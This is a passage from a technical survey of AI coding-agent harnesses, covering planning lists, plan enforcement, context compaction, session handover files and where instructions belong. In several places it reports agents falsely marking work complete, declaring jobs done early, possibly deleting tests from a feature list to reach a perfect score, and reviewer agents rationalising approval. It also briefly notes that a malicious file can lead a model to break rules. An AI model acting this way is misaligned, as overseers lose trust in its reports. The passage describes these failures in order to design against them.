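Without planning, the 30B model tended to stop early. Its median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended without an edit. Most of those runs ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns, and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%.

Many of the short runs may have ended by accident, when the model described what it had found without making a tool call. The planning package requires a tool call at the start and then puts a list of unfinished items at the end of every input, so the model reads it just before deciding what to do. This would make the model less likely to stop early, even if the list contained nothing useful about the bug.

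The pass rates support this reading. A run can't fix the bug without an edit, so every run that passed included one. Without planning, 31.4% of runs included an edit and 13.6% passed, so 43% of the runs with an edit succeeded. With planning, 72.2% included an edit and 25.2% passed, so 35% of the runs with an edit succeeded. The model attempted many more fixes when it planned, probably including some for harder problems that it would otherwise have abandoned, but its fixes were not more reliable.

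The strongest models tended instead to carry on too long. Planning shortened the median SWE-bench run from 108 to 74 turns for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Fan and colleagues used a language model to label each turn by its purpose, and found that most of the reduction came from less checking after an edit. A list may help a model stop instead of running another test, because it defines an end point.

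The researchers call the missing checks redundant, which is plausible given the small change in pass rates. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested reminders meant to make agents check their edits more often, and these raised the average pass rate in three of four comparisons. Fewer checks save money when an agent keeps confirming a fix that already works, but they would hurt an agent that already rarely runs its tests.

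Planning had mixed effects on the 120B model, and its results don't fall neatly between those of the other two. With planning, its share of SWE-bench runs without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%, and it used about 20% more turns on average. On Terminal-Bench, it used 15% fewer turns and solved the same number of tasks. A harness builder can't assume that a list will improve a mid-sized model's results or make it cheaper to run.

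With the package, the cost per solved SWE-bench problem fell from about $4.90 to $3.50 for the 550B model but rose from roughly 15 cents to 36 cents for the 30B model. The higher cost may still be a good trade for someone who needs the problem solved and can run only a small model.

### A todo list on short problems

Szeider tested a todo tool on a different kind of work, constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and other software, called a solver, searches for one. The agent, CP-Agent, writes these programs from descriptions of scheduling problems and puzzles, such as how to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. It usually writes and runs a single script, corrects it if the solver reports an error, and saves the result.

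In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 20 easy and 20 hard problems three times with the tool and three times without it. On the easy problems, it succeeded in 60 of 60 runs with the tool and 59 without it. On the hard ones, it succeeded in 45 of 60 runs with the tool and 52 without it.

Seven fewer successes may look like evidence that the list did harm, but chance could easily produce the gap. If all 120 runs on hard problems were independent, a difference of seven or more would occur about 16% of the time under Fisher's exact test. The runs are not really independent, because three attempts at the same problem tend to end the same way. Twelve of the 20 hard problems had the same number of successes in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from these eight:

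| Problem | Successes without the tool | Successes with the tool | Tokens without (thousands) | Tokens with (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball schedule | 3 | 0 | 752 | 181 |
| Crew | 3 | 0 | 80 | 137 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 3 | 0 | 62 | 286 |
| Letters-for-digits puzzle | 3 | 2 | 43 | 297 |
| Mario | 3 | 2 | 243 | 291 |
| Crossfigures | 0 | 2 | 1,986 | 1,592 |
| Progressive | 1 | 2 | 201 | 730 |
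| Sports | 0 | 1 | 112 | 712 |

A fairer test treats each problem as one observation. If the tool had no effect, each of the eight changes would have been equally likely to go the other way. Of the 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible combinations of directions, 84 give a net difference of seven or more in favour of one condition, a probability of 0.33. The experiment therefore does not show that the todo tool lowered the success rate.

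The increase in tokens and time is much clearer. The agent used more tokens with the tool on 38 of the 40 problems, including all 20 easy ones. On the easy problems, average token use rose from 15,000 to 44,000, and average time rose from 18 seconds to 38.

Szeider suggests that tracking tasks distracted the agent on some problems. That could explain the river riddle, where the agent used more than four times as many tokens with the tool and failed every time. It fits the basketball schedule less well, because there the agent used only a quarter as many tokens with the tool and failed in all three runs. The agent seems to have stopped too soon on the schedule, which is the same failure that the plan reduced for Fan's smallest model.

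A list had little opportunity to help in these sessions, because an easy problem took under half a minute and the problem description was never far from the end of the input. Without the tool, the agent had failed at least two of three attempts on each of the three problems that improved, and one of these problems took nearly two million tokens per attempt. A list might be more useful on such long jobs, but four extra successes in total are too few to show it. Szeider now leaves the tool off by default.

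### Plans that someone else wrote

The builder of the harness can also supply the plan. SWE-agent's system prompt contains a standard plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and check the edit with tests. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of this plan across 21,120 runs with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

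They also measured how closely each run followed its plan, with the formula

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent adds a phase that isn't in the plan. An agent that writes its reproduction test before looking at the code, but otherwise follows the standard plan, covers all four phases and has three of them in order. It scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.91. An agent that reads the code, edits it and stops scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.63.

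Removing the whole plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, since they went through most of the same phases without the plan. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, although that model had followed the plan less closely than the others. DeepSeek-R1's runs also became shorter, which resembles the early stopping of Fan's smallest model.

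Following a plan closely is not always a sign of good work. With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. With GPT-5 mini the pattern was, if anything, reversed, because the model skipped steps on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only when it had no plan. Much of this was chance variation between runs, but 4 to 16 problems per model remained after Liu, Dehghan and colleagues allowed for that. In the cases they inspected, the agent with a plan wrote a test to reproduce the bug, as instructed, but the test was faulty and the agent kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug, though they point out that it may have remembered the solution from training.

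A plan with a missing step did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less often when their plan omitted only that step than when they had no plan, apparently because they treated the remaining steps as the complete job. A todo list that omits the mobile app could likewise make an agent overlook it, even if the agent might have remembered it without the list.

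The results for DeepSeek-R1 exaggerate this harm. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and many of those runs ended early. It made the same mistake in 413 cases when the plan gained a final step, summarising the changes, which had little effect on the other three models. DeepSeek-R1 seems sensitive to almost any change in the prompt, so its failures are weak evidence about which plans are good.

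In one version, the harness inserted the standard plan again every five steps. Success rates improved for all four models, including on the subset of problems whose results were stable across three reruns of the standard plan. Yet only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues think the repeated plan kept agents from wandering into irrelevant directories. If so, it helped more by bringing them back to the general task than by getting them to carry out each phase.

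### When a plan matches what the model would do anyway

Comparing an agent's behavior with and without a plan can understate the plan's influence. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) studied tasks with two useful pieces of information, A and B, such as two of a customer's orders in a simulated shop. The agent could read either one first. The researchers gave the model a plan that put A first, an otherwise identical plan that put B first, or no plan, and recorded what it read.

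In the shop, GPT-5.6 Luna read A first 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Two comparisons of these figures give very different impressions:

Effect of removing the plan: 90.9 − 84.9 = 6.0 points

Effect of switching the priority: 90.9 − 0.3 = 90.6 points

The model followed whichever plan it had. Because it usually did A first even without a plan, removing the A-first plan changed little, and testing only removal could make the plan seem to have almost no effect.

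Luna's habit of starting with A depended on the order of the customer's account list. In a second set of shop tasks, Luna without a plan started with A 96.7% of the time when A was at the top of the list, and never when the list was reversed. Reversing the list raised the measured effect of removing the A-first plan from 3.3 to 100 points, while the effect of switching priorities stayed at 100. An ablation can therefore make the same plan look useless or decisive, depending on how the harness sorts a list.

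On coding tasks, a strong model may find, edit and test the code in the order it would have written on a todo list, so removing the list changes little. The small differences for Fan's larger models therefore don't show that those models ignored their plans. A plan probably has more influence when the user wants something the model wouldn't do by default.

A plan can change what an agent does first without helping it finish the task. Li, Ning and Kong ran three models on 40 complete tasks, three times under each condition. Compared with no plan, the plans changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. For the shop and airline tasks, every confidence interval included or touched zero. The largest fall was for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 12 office, travel and banking tasks. It succeeded in all 36 runs without a plan and in 29 of 36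 with the B-first plan. On the airline tasks, the plans increased the same model's token use by about half but barely changed its success rate.

These plans could do little to improve success, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which either order was acceptable. The study clearly shows that a model will follow a stated priority, and in the shop and airline tasks a single sentence produced most of the effect. It provides much less evidence about jobs where the order matters, such as backing up a database before changing its structure.

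### Enforcing the plan

In all of these studies, the model was free to depart from the plan. When Liu, Dehghan and colleagues changed the plan to put the reproduction test after the edit, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first. A harness can enforce a plan by refusing any action that isn't the plan's next step.

Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, tried this with a robot. Their system builds on an agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that lets a language model control a robot through tools, for example to describe a camera image, follow a person or set a destination. Before the robot acts, the model has to write a plan *P*, a sequence of tool calls. The harness then restricts what it can do at each step:

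π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, P) = 0 for every tool a<sub>t</sub> that is not in A<sub>P</sub>(t)

Here π is the probability of choosing tool a<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, s<sub>t</sub> is what the agent can observe, and A<sub>P</sub>(t) is the tool that the plan specifies for that step. The model can avoid the restriction only by making a new plan.

The researchers compared four arrangements in simulation, with 20 trials for each combination of model and task. In the hardest task, the robot followed a person to a red shelf, handled unrelated requests, and then had to lead the way back to it. The last column gives totals across all three tasks and four models.

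| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi K2 | All tasks and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit plan | 11/20 | 6/20 | 8/20 | 10/20 | 137/240 |
| Plan written but not stored | 15/20 | 7/20 | 8/20 | 13/20 | 163/240 |
| Plan stored in the model's input | 15/20 | 7/20 | 10/20 | 13/20 | 176/240 |
| Plan stored and enforced | 15/20 | 11/20 | 14/20 | 14/20 | 193/240 |

Most of the improvement came from having a plan. Writing and storing one gained the agents 39 successes, and enforcement added 17 more. On the shelf task, enforcement helped the two GPT-OSS models most and GPT-4o not at all. Nine extra successes in 80 trials on that task could be due to chance, and Mahmud and colleagues describe the simulation results as trends rather than significant differences.

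On a real robot, the full system with GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, against 23 of 40 for the original NASA agent. That gap could also be due to chance. The drop in wasted tool calls is more convincing. Repeated calls fell from 19.0% to 6.1% of the total, and invalid or failed calls from 21.7% to 8.1%. The original agent had neither a stored plan nor enforcement, so this comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

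Enforcement also does not protect against a bad plan. Ten trials with the full system failed, and the researchers recorded an incorrect or invented plan in ten trials with that system. Since they counted causes only among failed trials, a faulty plan seems to have contributed to every failure.

This method suits a robot with a short list of tools and tasks that need only a few of them. It would be hard to apply to a coding agent, because an item such as "Fix the login bug in the mobile app" doesn't specify tool calls, and almost any file read or shell command might be part of it. The model also can't predict at turn 2 which commands it will need at turn 30. A coding harness can more easily enforce a weaker rule, such as OPENDEV's block on finishing while items are open, or a ban on editing files until the user approves the plan.

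### Lists that no longer match the work

A model usually writes its list before it has read much of the code. In the login-bug session, it might discover at turn 15 that the website and the mobile app use the same faulty function on the server. One edit would then fix both, but the list would still show the mobile app as separate, unfinished work. If the model leaves that item open, OPENDEV will send it back to work up to two times, even though nothing remains to be done. If the user adds a request at turn 20 and the model doesn't add it to the list, the harness will let the agent stop once the listed items are finished, with the new request undone.

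Appending the list to every input makes an outdated list more prominent, since the model reads the old steps immediately before each action. Fan and colleagues try to keep the list current by having the model add tasks as it discovers them and by asking for updates next to every copy of the plan, but the model still has to notice that the plan has changed. A harness can detect some cases itself. For example, when the user sends a new message, it can ask the model to revise the list before doing anything else. It can also compare each rewritten list with the previous version and ask about any unfinished item that has disappeared.

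An item that the model marks "completed" without doing the work is harder to catch, because the status records what the model believes and the todo tool requires no evidence. The model may rely on the false status on later turns, just as the model in Serval's experiment kept counting from a false number.

One remedy is for the harness to attach a test to each item and mark the item completed only when that test passes, instead of letting the model decide. For the mobile app, the test might be an automated login on a simulated phone. This works only if someone has written a suitable test. A test written by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, as happened with the faulty reproduction tests in SWE-agent.

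If a todo item has no test, a second agent can check the work before the item is marked complete. Ji saw this as one advantage of Manus's separate planner. The second agent is of little use without access to the files and test results, because a reviewer that reads only the list will see items marked complete and approve them.

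## What carries the task across a full context window or a new session?

Some harnesses keep the todo list outside the conversation, so it survives when the context window fills up. Most of what an agent learns exists only in the conversation. The harness has to shorten that history when the window fills, and a new session starts without any of it.

Some of the removed text is easy to replace. The model can reread a source file or rerun a test, though a large test suite may take a while. Other information exists only in the history, such as the reason for choosing one fix over another or a remark the user made halfway through. Suppose that in the login-bug session the agent changed the format of the login tokens at turn 12, found that this broke the website, and changed it back. The code is now the same as it was before turn 12, so if the attempt is removed from the history, the agent may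 try the same change again.

A harness can replace old tool output with short stubs, have a model summarise older turns, or have the agent write the important points to files. Stubs and summaries keep one session going, while files can also carry the work into a new session.

### Stubs first, then a summary

Fan and colleagues combined stubs and summaries in a staged procedure, which their harness runs after every turn.

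1. The harness always keeps the system prompt, the original request and the most recent turns word for word. The recent turns can take up to 30% of the usable window, and always include at least the last two.
2. If the history fills less than 60% of the window, the harness changes nothing.
3. At 60%, it replaces large tool outputs in the middle of the history with stubs. Each stub gives the number of lines and characters removed. The harness saves the original output, and the model can get it back with a tool called `recall_event`.
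4. If the history still fills 85% of the window or more, the harness makes a separate call to the same model to summarise the oldest turns in the middle. The summary goes directly after the original request.

The summary has fixed headings for the goal, files touched, work done, work pending, errors and fixes, current state and next step. The instructions are to include exact file paths, function names and error messages.

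In the login-bug session, a 128,000-token window would reach the 60% threshold (76,800 tokens) just before turn 40. The table assumes that every old tool output is large enough to replace and that a stub takes 30 tokens.

| Part of the input at turn 40 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions and request | 10,045 | 10,045 |
| Turns 1–18: the model's replies and tool calls | 5,040 | 5,040 |
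| Turns 1–18: tool output | 26,460 | 540 |
| Turns 19–39, word for word | 36,750 | 36,750 |
| Todo list and reminder | 210 | 210 |
| **Total** | **78,505** | **52,585** |

The input would reach the threshold again about 14 turns later. At this rate of growth, stubs would be enough until around turn 220, when the model's own replies would push the total past 85%. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the harness would need a summary by about turn 34.

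Stubs free space in the context window, but they may not save money, because changing old text invalidates the cache from that point on. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, reprocessing the remaining text would cost about 31 cents more than reading it from the cache. The shorter input would save only half a cent per turn, so recovering that cost would take about 60 turns. The harness would replace more output, and lose the cache again, long before then. Fan and colleagues priced all input tokens at a single rate, so their cost figures leave out the effect of losing the cache.

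The procedure protects the first request but not later ones. If the user tells the agent at turn 15 not to touch the `migrations` folder, that message eventually becomes part of the middle, and the rule stays in context only if the summary includes it. OPENDEV's instruction to preserve all user messages in the summary reduces this risk.

### Results at four window sizes

Fan and colleagues compared the staged procedure against stubs alone, stubs plus the recall tool, summaries alone, and no management. They ran each version with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. Without management, a run failed when the history outgrew the window.

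The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified at the smallest and largest sizes.

| Model | 32k, no management | 32k, staged | 128k, no management | 128k, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 12.6% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Across the models and the four methods, managing the history raised the pass rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

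Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from overflowing. Without management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% the largest, while none did with any of the four methods. Managed runs split their work among phases in roughly the same proportions as unmanaged runs of the same length, but they lasted long enough to reach editing and testing.

The 35.7 points therefore measure the value of continuing over stopping altogether, which few builders would choose. The difference between the two staged columns better shows what an agent loses when it works with a shortened history. With a quarter of the window, the pass rate fell by 1.8 to 10.2 points, depending on the model. The loss is modest for so small a window, probably because a coding agent can reread most of what it needs from the project.

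The four methods had similar pass rates, so the main reason to choose the staged version is cost, which was lowest in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. At 32,000 tokens, the 120B model cost $0.17 per SWE-bench problem with the staged procedure and $0.35 with stubs alone, because runs that used only stubs kept the context window nearly full. With one run per task, small differences between the methods mean little.

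### Models rarely ask for removed output

The recall tool made no clear difference. Fan and colleagues compared stubs with and without it in 32 combinations of model, benchmark and window size. The version with recall did better in 15, worse in 14 and the same in 3, and averaged 0.36 points lower.

The models hardly used the tool, and in 36 of the 64 settings where it was available, they never called it. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task at 32,000 tokens to 0.007 at 128,000, and most of the calls came from the 30B model. In the setting with the heaviest use, that model made 4.3 calls per task on Terminal-Bench and solved three fewer tasks than without the tool.

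This may be partly because the model had an easier option. Each stub also suggests rereading the file or rerunning the command, which gives the current version rather than an old copy. A model also has to detect that information is missing before it looks for it. Saha's agent likewise did not open its memory store.

A store that depends on the model to look things up is therefore a poor place to keep anything the task requires. The blog Irrational Exuberance describes a harness that saves the conversation as a virtual file after compaction, so the agent can look up details it has lost. This adds little overhead and may occasionally help, but a project's standing rules are safer in text that the harness always includes or inserts when a set event occurs.

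### When the history is mostly screenshots

An agent that operates desktop programs can't always recover old information by opening a file. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* keeps the last three screenshots and replaces older ones with a placeholder containing a warning that the screen may have changed. It shortens old descriptions of windows to previews, saves the full text to disk, and never summarises the history.

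In November 2026, the researchers reported how removing this system affected Claude Opus 5 on 93 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of work on a real desktop. Each task involved several applications, for instance to copy a value from a spreadsheet into a document. Some tasks give partial credit.

| Configuration | Score out of 93 | Change | Runs that hit the 100-action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
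| Last three screenshots, state signals on | 83.19 | | 2 |
| Latest screenshot only, state signals off | 77.08 | −6.6 points | 7 |
| Every screenshot, state signals off | 78.08 | −5.5 points | 3 |

The state signals are the harness's reminders and its response to repeated failures. Both ablations switched off all these signals and also changed the number of screenshots. No run kept three screenshots with the signals off, so the experiment can't show which change caused the loss.

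Yu and colleagues suggest that an agent given only one screenshot can no longer see the window it is copying from, while an agent given all of them has to work out which are out of date. The model's input limit doesn't explain the second result, since no request exceeded it.

Each configuration ran only once. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap of six tasks about a fifth of the time. The researchers also chose tasks where they expected the change to hurt performance most, so the effect on desktop work in general is probably smaller than 6.6 points.

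### Files that carry a project between sessions

Compaction can keep a session going for a long time, but a project that takes days usually needs several sessions. The best-known design for working across sessions comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025). Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a short request, such as to build a clone of claude.ai, and let it work through many context windows.

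Even with compaction, the agent failed in two ways. It often tried to build the whole application at once and filled its context window in the middle of a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the application worked, and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution starts with a special first session, the initializer, which writes no features. It sets up:

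- a feature list, which expands the user's request into separate requirements, each with steps for testing it and a mark that shows whether it passes
- a progress file, where each session records what it did
- a script that gets the application running
- a repository in Git, a version-control system that stores every saved version of the code with a short message.

For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Every later session receives a different prompt, and the agent has to make progress in small steps, leave the code in working order and update the records. The feature list addresses the second failure because an agent that finds a working application can also see how many features remain.

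The list uses JSON, a strict data format. According to a 2026 talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer, Anthropic's team found that models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends JSON for test results and free text for progress notes. It also suggests telling the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Otherwise, an agent could reach a perfect score by deleting unbuilt features from the list.

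A new session can replace compaction even when the old one could continue. In a March 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction didn't stop this "context anxiety", but clearing the window and starting a new agent from a handover file did, though it took more tokens and time. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't behave this way, so Anthropic ran the newer harness as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

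A fresh session might also help an agent that has started copying its own mistakes, since the new session starts with the notes but not the transcript. None of the studies of inherited drift tested this.

### A handover file and the session that reads it

Suppose the login bug turns out to be part of a larger job, and the developer asks the agent to rebuild the login system for both the website and the mobile app. At the end of the third session, the feature list contains these entries, among others:

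```
{ "id": 12,
  "description": "User can log in on the website",
  "steps": ["Open the login page", "Enter a valid password",
            "Check that the account page appears"],
  "passes": true },
{ "id": 13,
  "description": "User can log in on the mobile app",
  "steps": ["Start the simulated phone", "Enter a valid password",
            "Check that the account page appears"],
  "passes": false }
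```

The agent has also added an entry to the progress file:

```
Session 3
- Fixed the check for expired tokens. Website login passes its test.
- Mobile login still fails: the app sends tokens in the old format.
- Tried the old format on the server. This broke the website. Undone.
- Next: feature 13. Change the app, not the server.
- User's rule: do not edit the migrations folder.
```

The fourth session begins with an empty history. Its prompt sets out a fixed start-up routine, similar to the one that Anthropic recommends.

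1. The agent checks which directory it is in, then reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent Git history.
2. It runs the script to start the application and tests a basic function, in this case the website login. If the test fails, the agent repairs the login before it adds anything new, even though feature 12 has a pass mark.
3. It chooses feature 13 because that feature hasn't passed and the notes name it as the next step.
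4. It changes the app to send tokens in the new format. The notes save it from trying the old format on the server again.
5. It follows the three test steps on the simulated phone. Only then does it change the mark to `true`, save the code in Git and write an entry for session 4.

Git alone would not have been enough here, because it stores only the code that the agent saved, and the failed change to the server was never saved. The progress file supplies the missing reason, and the feature list shows that the job isn't finished.

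The routine also avoids the problem with Fan's recall tool. The model doesn't have to detect that it is missing information, because the prompt instructs it to read the same few files every time. A harness can also put the files' contents into the first input, so that the agent can't skip them.

### Tests of handover notes

Anthropic's account reports what its engineers observed, not a controlled comparison. KC and Budathoki (2026) tested a simpler kind of handover in *Handoff Debt*, using 75 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They let the open model Qwen3.6-27B start each problem and interrupted it at three points: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished jobs.

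A second agent then took over each job. It always received the original request and the code as the first agent had left it. Beyond that, it received either nothing or one of three additions: a free-form summary, structured notes or the full record of the first agent's work. The structured notes had fixed fields for things such as changed files, test evidence, remaining doubts and changes that might need undoing. Software filled in some of the fields from the logs.

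The table gives the median number of events, where each action and each result counts as one, followed by the pass rate.

| Second agent | Code only | Free-form summary | Structured notes | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99; 46.4% | 53; 51.4% | 55; 50.8% | 41; 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49; 42.5% | 33; 44.2% | 39; 43.6% | 21; 49.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 175; 34.3% | 123; 43.6% | 125; 44.8% | 73; 49.2% |

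Notes reduced the median number of events by 20% to 46%. They also cut the total tokens read by 42% to 63%, because a slightly longer first input saved many turns of exploration. The effect on pass rates was smaller, and only Devstral's improvement was statistically significant.

When KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handovers three times with Qwen, the agents that received notes or the full record again needed 43% to 59% fewer events, so the saving was not just chance variation between runs.

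Agents without notes had to do the most work when the first agent had already edited the code in response to a failed test. They could see the edit but not the failure that had prompted it. This supports recording failed attempts, as in the example above.

Fixed fields make notes easier for a person or a program to check, but in this experiment they gave the agent no clear advantage over a free-form summary in solving problems. The full record did best, but its first input had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with notes. After several days of work, a full record would no longer fit in the context window.

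The pass rates also overstate how well the agents can finish another agent's work. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the second only had to leave the fix intact. In the 110 cases that still needed a solution, the second agent succeeded 13.6% to 23.6% of the time with the code alone, and 23.6% to 28.2% of the time with the form of handover that worked best for it. Each job also had only one handover, while most projects built with Anthropic's method would have many more.

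### Summaries of summaries

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to test what happens over several handovers. In one, the player must set two dials to match a lamp display, then press buttons in the right order before time runs out. Each attempt, called a life, earns between 0 and 5 marks.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of at most 300 characters. This length was enough in principle, because a designer had stated the rules of every world within the limit, and all six models scored at least 4.6 with the designer's note.

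All six learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent on its fourth life, and for the other two it did worse.

To find out why, Liu varied what the note's writer could see and what the next player received. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost most, averaged over lives 5 to 8:

| Arrangement | Mean score |
|---|---|
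| *R*: player gets a note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| *C*: player gets a note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| *F*: player gets the full record | 4.29 |
| *M*: single agent remembers everything | 4.24 |

The total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

The first part, the effect of changing to a new agent, was close to zero. The second is the loss from compressing the record once. The third, 70% of the total, came from writing each note from the previous one. A rule may become clear only from comparing several lives, and by then the observations that would reveal it are missing from the notes.

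These ten worlds exaggerate the problem. Over all 56, access to the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost. It also helped weaker models less. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it recovered 40% of the loss on that model's ten worst worlds. A coding agent loses less than a player in these worlds because most of its evidence is still in the project's files.

The result is still a reason for caution about a common design, used in Fan's harness, which has the model update the previous summary with new events. Each summary after the first is then partly a summary of a summary. Liu recommends saving the original record outside the model's input and using it to write the next summary. This makes better use of the saved record than waiting for the agent to search it, though reading a long record at every compaction would use many tokens.

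Instructing the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. Increasing the note's length limit from 300 to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain.

### Errors that a note passes on

Notes can also contain errors. Liu checked each note against the true rules and tracked individual statements from one note to the next. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a correct statement in the next note 89% of the time. It repeated a false statement 60% of the time, corrected it only 16% of the time, and left it out the rest of the time. If these rates stayed constant, about one false statement in five would survive three more handovers unchanged. False statements made up only 6% of the facts in later notes, so omissions were the larger problem.

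An error in a coding agent's notes may last longer if the next agent never tests it. KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat the notes as historical evidence and inspect the code before relying on them. But on jobs that still needed a solution, Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them. The researchers point to notes that left out crucial evidence and agents that trusted the first agent's interpretation too much.

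Pass marks are particularly risky because later sessions use them to decide what to skip. If the agent in session 3 had marked feature 13 as passing after testing only the website, session 4 would have moved on to something else. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work. In the follow-up harness, a separate agent clicks through the running application before accepting a feature. That agent needed several rounds of adjustment because early versions found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway.

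The test at the start of each session catches false marks only for the functions it covers. With 200 features, a quick login test leaves nearly all the marks unchecked. A harness could start every session by running the stored steps for a few features marked as passing, and change the mark on any that fail. This would take longer, but the agent would find a broken feature before building several more on top of it.

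## What belongs in the system prompt?

In the handover example, the user's rule against editing the `migrations` folder reaches the next session only because the agent wrote it down. A permanent rule could go in the system prompt instead, but a prompt containing every such rule would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one job. Harness builders therefore divide instructions among the prompt, tool descriptions, files and code.

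### Where an instruction can go

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* compares most of the options in the company's own harness. The table adds tool descriptions.

| Place | When the model reads it | After compaction | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | On every call | Unchanged | The agent's role and general way of working |
| Tool description | On every call, unless the harness holds it back until needed | Unchanged | How to use that tool |
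| Project file (`CLAUDE.md`) | From the start of the session | Claude Code rereads it | Build commands, project layout, conventions |
| Rule tied to a file path | When the agent reads a matching file | Gone until the agent reads a matching file again | Constraints on one part of the code |
| Skill | Name and description from the start, the rest on use | Claude Code restores recently used skills, up to a size limit | Procedures, such as a release checklist |
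| Hook | Only if the hook returns a message | Unaffected | Actions that must always or never happen |

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the project file as a user message directly after the system prompt, not as part of it. Many other harnesses read a similar file called `AGENTS.md`.

Of these places, only the system prompt gives the model general instructions with the highest authority before its first action on every job. Anthropic writes that text there carries more weight than project files, rules or skills. It suits behaviour that code can't enforce, such as how the agent reasons and which tools it prefers. The wording can matter a lot; goal drift fell under Arike's stronger prompt. But the builder writes the prompt without knowing the user's project, so it is a poor place for project-specific instructions.

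A tool description keeps instructions next to the tool they concern, so if the harness withholds the tool, it withholds the instructions too. Project files are a good place for facts that a team knows but the harness builder doesn't.

Anthropic advises using a hook for the `migrations` rule, because a model may break a written rule in a long session or after reading a malicious file. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a script that checks the path before each edit and blocks changes to protected files. The agent can still change those files through shell commands. Preventing that requires further permission rules and a sandbox, which limits the files that commands can write to.

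### How OPENDEV assembles its prompt

A system prompt can vary between sessions. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, OPENDEV stores its prompt as separate sections, each with a priority number and some with a condition. Suppose the login-bug project is a Git repository and the developer has chosen an Anthropic model. OPENDEV builds the prompt for that combination before the first request.

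1. **Filter.** It checks each section's condition against the current environment. The rules for Git stay in because the project is a repository. Of the sections written for particular model providers, only Anthropic's stays in. OPENDEV drops the others without opening their files.
2. **Sort.** It orders the remaining sections by priority number, lowest first, so the agent's identity comes before details of the session.
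3. **Load.** It reads each file, removes notes meant for human editors, and replaces placeholders with real names. For example, `${EDIT_TOOL.name}` becomes `edit_file`.
4. **Join.** It combines the sections with the text that defines the agent's role and a description of the working environment.

For Anthropic models, the harness also splits the system prompt into a stable part, usually 80% to 90% of the text, and a part that depends on the session. It marks only the stable part for caching, so a change in the environment details doesn't invalidate the cache.

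OPENDEV's optional thinking phase gets a much shorter prompt. Bui left out the guidance on using tools because it might push the model to act before it had finished thinking.

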